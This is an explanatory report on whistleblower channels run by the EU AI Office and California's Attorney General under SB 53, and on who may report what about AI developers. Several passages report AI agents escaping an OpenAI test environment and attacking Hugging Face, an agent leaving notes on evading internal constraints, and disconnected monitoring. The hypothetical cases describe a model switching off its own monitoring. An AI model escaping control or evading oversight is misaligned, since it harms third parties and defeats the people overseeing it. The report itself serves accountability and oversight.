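# Whistleblower channels run by AI regulators for employees of AI developers

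## What the channels are and why supervisors need reports from inside

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through work. They may report to a company hotline, a journalist or a charity, or to a supervisor, a public authority that oversees an industry's compliance with the law. A regulator-run channel is a reporting route that the supervisor itself operates. Two of these channels matter most for people who work at developers of artificial intelligence (AI). One is the AI Act Whistleblower Tool of the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind ChatGPT). The other leads to California's Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called by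 its bill number, SB 53.

Lawyers sort disclosures by recipient. An internal disclosure goes to someone inside the company, such as a manager or the board. An external disclosure goes to a public authority, so every report through a regulator-run channel is external. A public disclosure goes to everyone, through the press or an online post. These categories affect an employee's legal protection. SB 53 protects disclosures to a list of recipients that does not include journalists.

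People also tend to confuse anonymity with confidentiality. Anonymity means the authority does not know who reported, whereas confidentiality means it knows but must not tell anyone. An anonymous whistleblower does not have to trust the authority to keep a secret, but the contents of the report can still identify its source. If only four people saw a test result, for example, quoting it narrows the possible sources to those four. In either case, the whistleblower risks retaliation, which is any harm an employer does to a worker because of a report, from dismissal to a lawsuit over a secrecy agreement.

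### What the two laws demand of developers

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. It typically lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. The major developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires the biggest companies to write frameworks and follow them.

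SB 53 applies to frontier developers, who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
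- publish, when it releases a new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
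- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. A critical safety incident is one of four listed events, such as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Each violation of the duties above can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million.

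The developer largely decides how demanding its framework is. The California State Assembly (2025) noted in a committee analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Employees of a company with a vague framework therefore have fewer breaches to report.

In the European Union, the AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk means the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the research organisation METR, gives the threshold as 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and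 xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories must assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must also let independent evaluators examine a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

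### Why these duties are hard to check from outside

Most of what the two laws govern happens where only staff can see it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. But legislators removed one direct means of verification, the independent audits that an earlier version of the bill required from 2030. The California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

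In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the group had misread the framework, although the company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". An outside group has little evidence except the framework and the company's release documents, so the dispute was about what a sentence meant. An employee might have known which safeguards the company had switched on and how the people who approved the release understood the rule at the time.

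Incidents are even harder to see. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. No court has ruled on these claims. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face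 hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

Many such incidents may fall outside SB 53's reporting duty. The state considered even the Hugging Face hack to be below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is because three of the four events in the law's definition require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Fortune, 2026).

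A whistleblower might not have been able to prevent the attack, because an employee can report only what some employee knows, and by OpenAI's account nobody there knew that the agents were loose. The weeks before the attack provide a better case for inside reports. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts from other states cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to get free of the company's internal constraints and that earlier tests had turned up disconnected monitoring systems. Staff could have reported signs like these before anyone outside suffered harm. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect its personnel from any adverse action for whistleblowing.

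Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, but when a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. This makes internal use the least visible of these risks. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. For a model that stays inside, the state receives a summary of whatever assessment the company chose to make, and that summary is exempt from California's public records law. Which companies SB 53 binds also depends on how much computing a model took to train, and those figures are private. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

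In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the employees say they were fired for speaking out about safety, while the company says it was over their handling of sensitive information. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs themselves still control how much the public hears about their safety failures. Supervisors can learn more than the public does. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, and his complaint gives a count of incidents well above the published one. But a supervisor needs a reason to open an investigation and some idea of what to ask for, and an inside report can supply both.

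### Who does what

The AI Office in Brussels runs the whistleblower tool and also supervises the companies. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two other channels the office runs: a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, and a route for firms that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. National authorities enforce other parts of the AI Act, so the right recipient for a report depends on the type of system and the rule at issue.

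In California, the Attorney General receives whistleblowers' reports and is the only official who can sue a developer for the penalties in SB 53. OES receives the companies' own incident reports and their summaries on internal use through a portal. The portal also takes incident reports from members of the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. OES must review what developers send and may review what the public sends. Either authority may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security.

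The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in without a legal violation. An employee could therefore make a fully protected report of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law to an official who can do little except pass it on. Outsiders cannot yet tell how often this happens, because the Attorney General's duty to publish yearly, anonymised information on these reports begins only on January 1, 2027.

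### How the channels came about

The demand for such channels came from AI companies' own staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Within about a week OpenAI apologised,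 promised not to cancel vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

On June 4, 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six of them withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies for four commitments:

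- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, with trade secrets protected;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

With the last demand, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public. A working channel therefore has some value to companies too.

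Hilton and colleagues also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, for example, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face escape and warned a government body beforehand would have been protected, with no statute to cite.

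One remedy is to protect reports of danger whether or not the company broke a rule. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged California to do this in April 2025. They warned that protecting only reports of a company breaking its own policies would give companies a reason to keep those policies weak. They also asked for a secure government hotline or office for AI reports. They argued that protection achieves little if no one in government knows how to handle the reports, and that a hotline would also help companies by lowering the risk that trade secrets leak to competitors.

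SB 53, which the Governor signed on September 29, 2025, addressed part of this. It made false safety statements and failures to follow safety frameworks illegal, so any employee can report them under the older statute. It also protects covered employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The law created no new office to receive these reports. Since January 2026, covered employees have been able to make them through the Attorney General's existing general whistleblower hotline.

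The European Commission opened a dedicated whistleblower channel for the AI Act on November 24, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites people with a professional connection to a provider to report violations of the Act, anonymously if they wish. A provider's failure to address a systemic risk may well be a violation in itself. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, did not automatically cover the AI Act until August 2, 2026, and that until then whistleblowers had to rely chiefly on confidentiality.

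### The path of a report

Suppose an engineer in California learns that her team released a model without a test that the company's safety framework requires. She must first work out whether the law lets her report it, which depends on her job and on what she can reasonably believe. She then files the report, by name or anonymously, and chooses which documents to attach. Her employer may find out or guess that she reported it, and whether she keeps her job, or wins it back, depends on her legal protection. Meanwhile, the authority must establish whether the test was skipped without asking the company questions that reveal her identity. If the evidence holds up, the Attorney General decides whether to sue. An engineer in Paris who writes to the AI Office goes through the same stages under different rules. A report can fail at any stage. Even a true, well-documented report achieves nothing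 if the supervisor cannot confirm it without exposing its source, or confirms it but finds that the developer has broken no duty.

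## Who may report, and what may be reported

The eligibility tests serve different purposes in the EU and California. In the EU, they describe the people for whom the AI Office built its tool. In California, they determine whom the law protects if an employer retaliates. Anyone with information about a possible violation of state or federal law may call the California Attorney General's hotline, according to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). People who don't meet the California tests can therefore still report, but without the law's protection against retaliation.

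### The EU tool

A person who is thinking of writing to the AI Office has three questions to answer:

1. Is she professionally connected to the company?
2. Does the AI Office supervise that company for the model or system concerned?
3. Is her concern a breach of the AI Act?

A whistleblower's connection to the provider can be fairly loose. The European Commission describes the tool's users only as people "professionally connected" to a provider and doesn't list who qualifies. In ordinary language the phrase includes employees, managers, contractors and shareholders. The Whistleblower Directive names all of these groups, so any of them may also be legally protected if they meet its other conditions. A customer who has only used the product should use the office's complaint tool instead.

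The AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models on the EU market, including American companies. It also supervises some AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), mainly those built by the same company as the underlying model. If a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a national authority normally oversees the tool, and the firm's employees should report to that authority.

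The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations". The word "other" implies that a harmful practice counts only if it violates the Act, so danger alone is not a ground for a report. This limit matters less for the most capable models, because their providers have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths for that duty. An employee of such a provider who thinks her company has ignored a serious danger can often describe the omission as a breach. Providers of less capable general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, so an employee there who fears a danger may have no breach to report.

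### California: is the employer a frontier developer?

In California the questions run in this order:

1. Is the employer a frontier developer?
2. Is the person an employee, with a contract under California law?
3. Does her information point to a violation of SB 53? Any employee may report one.
4. If it points to a danger that breaks no law, is she a covered employee, and could the danger cause harm of the kind and size that SB 53 requires?

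The threshold of 10^26 computing operations applies to the total used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A model can therefore cross the threshold through a series of upgrades, even if no single run would have reached it.

Many employees will not know this total, and outsiders can only estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning.

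Anthropic's staff may still have rights under SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's word "most" allows for one. His statement also covers only models released in 2026, whereas the law counts older models, unreleased models and training runs that have only just begun. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter under backslashN's post, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov is inferring this from outside the company, and he lowered his estimate for another line of Claude models after reading Kaplan's statement.

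A more practical clue for an employee is whether the company gives notice of whistleblower rights. Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either with a notice that stays up in the workplace or with a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that does this presumably believes that SB 53 applies to it, but one that does not could still be covered and breaking the rule.

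If an employee wrongly believes that her employer is a frontier developer, Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's main protection for whistleblowers, would not help her because it binds only frontier developers. Section 1102.5, the older general statute, binds every employer and protects anyone with reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation. She might keep that protection despite a reasonable mistake about how much compute her employer used in training, though a court would have to accept this reading.

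What an employee can report also depends on the company's revenue, because only large frontier developers must have a safety framework and follow it. An employee of a smaller frontier developer can report a false statement about catastrophic risk, an undisclosed critical safety incident or a missing transparency report (the document that must accompany a new model), but not a failure to follow a safety framework.

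The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as overestimates of the compute used to train Claude show. A test based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but a developer could not apply it until the model existed.

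The review will not itself change anyone's rights. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine which companies it covered, but the Legislature now has to pass any change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among the concessions to opponents. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered it an open question which companies should be covered. That month, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and wider reporting of incidents. If the Legislature adopted these recommendations, employees at many more companies would have violations to report.

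### Reporting a violation

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a violation of SB 53. It also protects those who warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law.

The restriction to covered employees makes little difference to who may report violations. Section 1102.5 protects every employee who tells a government agency about a breach of state or federal law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not covered. So a lawyer, a press officer or a salesperson can report that the company has broken its framework.

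The Institute for Law & AI considers this the law's major success, because employees can now correct, at least to the authorities, what their companies tell the public about safety. Its examples include a misleading statement about the framework, a change to the framework without a published justification, and a failure to report a critical safety incident. An employee who reports such a failure also reveals the incident. Near misses are harder to report, because a company that keeps quiet about one has usually not broken the reporting rule unless the model deceived its developer.

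For either kind of report, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows what she claims. She does not have to prove it, and she may be wrong. For example, she might see a release checklist with one test left blank and a manager's message telling the team to move on. She would then have reasonable cause to believe that nobody ran the test, even if another team had run it without telling her. A rumour alone would probably not be enough.

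### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

A report of a danger that breaks no law must meet a much longer definition. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger and that it results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm.

The harm must also exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in the company's share price does not count towards it. All of this must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

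- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes some risks. A model's output does not count if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this type. Lawful federal government activity does not count either, nor does harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's own contribution was immaterial.

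The 50-person threshold has no precedent in whistleblower law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. New York, for example, protects employees who report significant harm to even one person. The institute also points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times and still fall outside the definition, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people would be excluded for the same reason, and because giving such advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

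Cyberattacks directed by humans are another large gap. The institute reads the definition as excluding them at any scale. That reading is open to some dispute, because the definition depends on whether a human oversaw the conduct, not on who ordered it. A criminal who launches an AI agent and leaves it alone for a week has arguably provided no meaningful oversight, but an employee who relied on that argument would be taking a risk.

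SB 53 specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. If an engineer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help kill ten thousand people, she cannot tell from the statute whether the risk is "material". This uncertainty may deter more people from reporting than the threshold of 50 people does, because few who worry about an AI catastrophe expect it to kill fewer than 50.

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that a good-faith concern should be enough, but whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, and companies will litigate every qualification. She also objects to the exclusion for federal activity, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people. The institute, by contrast, calls the reasonable cause standard friendly to whistleblowers.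 The law's text supports the institute on the standard of belief, since an employee does not need proof. But Luskin is right that an employee must have reasonable cause to believe quite a lot: that the harm could be large enough, that one incident could cause it, and that it would come about in one of the listed ways.

In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked another company without human direction, which fits the list. But an OpenAI employee who had warned of such an escape beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the state considered the actual attack below the law's threshold. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has since called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake.

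The developer's main safety duties apply to frontier models, but the whistleblower sections refer to foundation models, a term that covers general-purpose models of any size. Once a company has trained one model above 10^26 operations, its covered employees can also report catastrophic risks from its smaller models, which may make up most of its releases.

### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 protects only covered employees when they report a danger that breaks no law. It defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and lawyers disagree about how many people that includes.

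The broad reading starts from the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it leads to loss of property. Anyone who works on information security helps to prevent this, so a substantial share of a company's staff might be covered. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. An employee who has personally received a yearly notice of her rights as a covered employee has good evidence that her company considered her covered when it sent the notice.

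The institute sees one advantage in restricting the protection to the people responsible for these risks. They are also the best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed, which would help an Attorney General's office that has to separate real dangers from misunderstandings. Luskin answers that employees need a way to report whatever their role, and that the definition leaves out many well-qualified people.

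The critics' argument is stronger. Anyone can call the hotline, so the restriction does not keep out uninformed reports. It only removes protection from the people who make them, including those who are right. The reasonable-cause requirement already excludes guesswork. Job titles are also a poor guide to who knows what in an AI company. An engineer who keeps training runs going may be the first to notice that a model has switched off its monitoring, even if she is not responsible for safety incidents.

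Other legislators have drafted this protection without limiting it to safety staff or setting such a high threshold. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected AI workers who reported "a substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer had broken no law.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is fair for an employee outside the safety team who fears a danger that breaks no law, but it is too strong for violations, which every employee can report.

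### Why contractors fall outside

Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 both protect employees. An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors of large developers, as the California State Assembly recorded at the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

The change excludes contractors, who include some of the people who know most about a model's dangers. AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The argument for better-informed reports is a reason to include contractors, because an outside tester may understand a risk better than most of the company's own staff.

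Some contractors may still qualify as employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a person who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) alerts developers to California's expansive definition of "employee" and to joint-employer liability, under which two companies can both count as a worker's employer. A worker sent to an AI company by a staffing agency might use the joint-employer rule, but she would learn whether it applied to her only after she had reported, lost her position and sued.

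The institute notes that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so a researcher in a company's London office probably has no protection under either section.

### Three invented cases

An evaluator is an employee of a large frontier developer in San Francisco. In its framework, the company promises to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons. Two days before a release, she learns that nobody has run the test and that a manager has approved the release anyway.

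In California she is almost certainly a covered employee, since assessing such risks is her job. She should check whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations, because SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models, and a company that skips a voluntary test on a smaller model may have broken no legal duty. She should also check when the framework requires the test, because section 1107.1 protects reports that the developer "has violated" the law. If the test must come before anyone approves a release, the violation has already happened. If it must come only before the release itself, the company still has two days to comply and has not yet committed a violation. She could then rely on the danger ground instead, if she has reason to think the model could help someone kill more than 50 people. Releasing the model untested would be a clear violation, and also publishing a statement that the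 company ran the test would probably be another.

In the EU she qualifies as a person with a professional connection to a provider. She should describe the omission as a failure to assess a systemic risk, because a promise in a company's framework is not itself EU law. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than SB 53's, so the AI Act may require an assessment of a model that is too small for SB 53 to cover.

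A contractor hired for six months to test models for the company has read the same messages as the evaluator.

His position with the AI Office is nearly the same as hers. In California he can call the hotline with the same facts, and the Attorney General can act on them, but neither section protects him if the company ends his contract the next day. His best hope is to persuade a court that he was in fact an employee, though having worked there for only six months may weaken that argument. If he is instead an employee of an evaluation firm, section 1102.5 arguably protects him from retaliation by that firm because he is reporting a violation of law, but it does not stop the AI company from ending its contract with the firm.

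**An engineer fears a danger, but her company has broken no rule.** She builds the software that lets her company's AI agents work for days without supervision. She believes an agent could spread from a customer's network and shut down hospitals in several cities. The company has run every test in its framework, published the results accurately and released the product.

In California, her protection depends first on whether she is a covered employee. If part of her job is to keep agents under control, she has a good argument that she is, and the risk she fears fits the definition because it is a cyberattack without human oversight that could kill more than 50 people in a single incident. She would need specific support for that fear, such as logs of agents trying to leave their assigned network. If her job is only to make the agents faster, she probably isn't covered, and section 1102.5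 would not protect her because she has no violation to report. If she instead fears that criminals will direct the agents against hospitals, she might have no protection even as a covered employee, regardless of how many patients could die.

Her concern has a better chance with the AI Office, where she does not need to belong to a safety team or show that more than 50 people could die. Her report does have to concern a breach. The company's testing does not rule one out, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. If the company never considered the danger to hospitals, she can report that omission. If it considered the danger and judged its safeguards sufficient, she is asking the AI Office to overrule the company on a technical question, and she will need evidence that the safeguards fail.

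## Choosing a channel and filing the report

The evaluator who knows that nobody ran the biological-weapons test can tell the AI Office, California's Attorney General, OES or someone inside the company. She does not have to report internally first. Koivula and Koch summarise the Whistleblower Directive as allowing people to report internally, to an authority or, in certain cases, publicly. The Institute for Law & AI considers the free choice between internal and external routes a strength of California's law. She can also use several routes at once. Her choice should depend mostly on how soon the harm could happen, how many colleagues know what she knows, and whether she needs a reply.

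### The AI Act Whistleblower Tool

The tool combines an online report form with a secure inbox. The reporter can write in any official EU language, withhold her name, and attach supporting documents. The Commission accepts information in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, so she can submit a screenshot or a spreadsheet.

After an anonymous reporter sends her report, the inbox is her only link to the office. Staff post questions and progress updates there, and she can reply without revealing who she is. She has to remember to check it, because the office has no address for sending her reminders. If she loses access to the inbox, staff cannot ask her follow-up questions, and the case may depend on her answers.

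Pingen lists the deadlines the office has set itself. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. A long investigation may still be running by then, so the feedback may not include a result.

Reporters can ask the office whether it is the right recipient. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, the service includes advice on the whistleblowing process, including when a report about a less powerful system should go to a national agency. At launch, the Commission also welcomed information on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The office can enforce only the AI Act, but someone who cannot tell whether a danger breaches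 the Act may still get an expert opinion on it.

A private company supplies the software. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the complaint tool carries the copyright notice of EQS Group, a software firm. The whistleblower tool presumably comes from the same supplier, since Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, gives addresses for both tools on the same commercial platform, Integrity Line. A reporter therefore relies on a contractor's security as well as on officials' discretion. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), certified encryption protects reports throughout the process, but encryption cannot hide a name that the reporter has left in the text or in a file's properties.

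Three staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). This is a reading of the launch documents by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who want to raise concerns about AI companies. AIWI had advised the Commission on the channel's policies, so it was not a neutral reviewer, but it still wrote that it could not verify the protections in practice.

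The Commission says former employees can use the tool, so a person can leave the company before reporting. People outside the EU can use it too, but AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech warn that doing so gives them no EU protection from retaliation. California law may not protect an employee in San Francisco who reports only to the AI Office. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people within the company. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but only about breaches of state or federal law, and a court might not count an office in Brussels as such an agency. Her safety may therefore depend entirely on remaining unidentified, though she can reduce the risk by also giving the facts to the Attorney General.

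### The two EU complaint channels

The AI Office's other two channels require a name. On the AI Act Complaint Tool, a complainant must identify herself, give contact details, state the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. She receives a reference number for later correspondence. The European Commission treats these complaints as confidential and refers one to a national authority only if the complainant has consented.

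This tool is for complaints about the finished AI systems that the office supervises itself, such as AI features inside very large online platforms. It does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to assess systemic risk. An employee who uses it by mistake to report a breach of those duties gives up her anonymity and probably achieves nothing.

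The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel through which companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The company completes a template, signs it and sends it by email. It must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough reasons and information for the Commission to assess the allegation. According to PPC Land, the channel's privacy statement gives the accused party access to the file so that it can defend itself, which means a company that complains about its model supplier can expect the supplier to find out. PPC Land also reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case.

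Under these rules, a member of the public who suspects that a model provider never assessed its systemic risks cannot use any of the three channels, because she has no professional connection to the provider, she does not build on the model, and the complaint tool excludes that subject.

### The California hotline

California takes reports by telephone, and a notice from its Department of Industrial Relations lists the number as 1-800-952-5225. When the EU tool opened, AIWI expected the California Attorney General to introduce a channel in line with SB 53. However, there appears to be no separate form for AI reports, and callers share the line with people reporting every other kind of corporate wrongdoing.

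Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, governs the hotline and requires the Attorney General to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". For a complaint about toxic waste, for example, that authority will usually be another agency. A report that a developer has broken SB 53 ought to stay with the Attorney General, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The person who answers the phone may not know this, so a caller should begin by naming SB 53 and section 1107.1, and ask for the report to go to the lawyers in the Attorney General's office who enforce that law.

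During the initial review of a call to California's hotline, the Attorney General or the agency that takes over the call must keep confidential what the caller disclosed, including her identity and her employer's. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the state's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, which is wrong about the hotline's confidentiality. Section 1102.7 does not define when the initial review ends, however, and it imposes no duty of confidentiality afterwards. The duty covers only information that comes through the hotline, so a letter to the Attorney General might not qualify. The section does not require callers to give a name, but it gives them no right to report anonymously.

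SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from California's public records law, so neither her company nor a journalist can obtain it with a records request. The exemption does not mention reports from other employees.

Under Section 1102.7, a call also cannot by itself start the limitation period for a lawsuit. If officials leave a report unread for a year, the call alone does not use up the time for bringing a case.

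A caller to the hotline gets very little response compared with a user of the EU tool. Neither section 1102.7 nor SB 53 requires the Attorney General to acknowledge a report, ask follow-up questions or tell the caller what became of it. An anonymous caller who leaves no contact details can't be asked to clarify if the first official misunderstands her. She also can't send documents by phone. She should note the time of the call, who answered and what she told them, and ask how to submit a written version. Under SB 53, covered employees "may" use the hotline, so they are free to write to the Attorney General instead or as well.

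When the EU tool opened, Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers, argued that California's law falls short of the European standard. It said an external channel should be anonymous and have enough staff who understand the technical issues. The comparison is fair as far as filing goes, because an evaluator who wants to explain a missing biological test is more likely to be understood in a written exchange with AI specialists than on a general hotline.

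### The Office of Emergency Services portal

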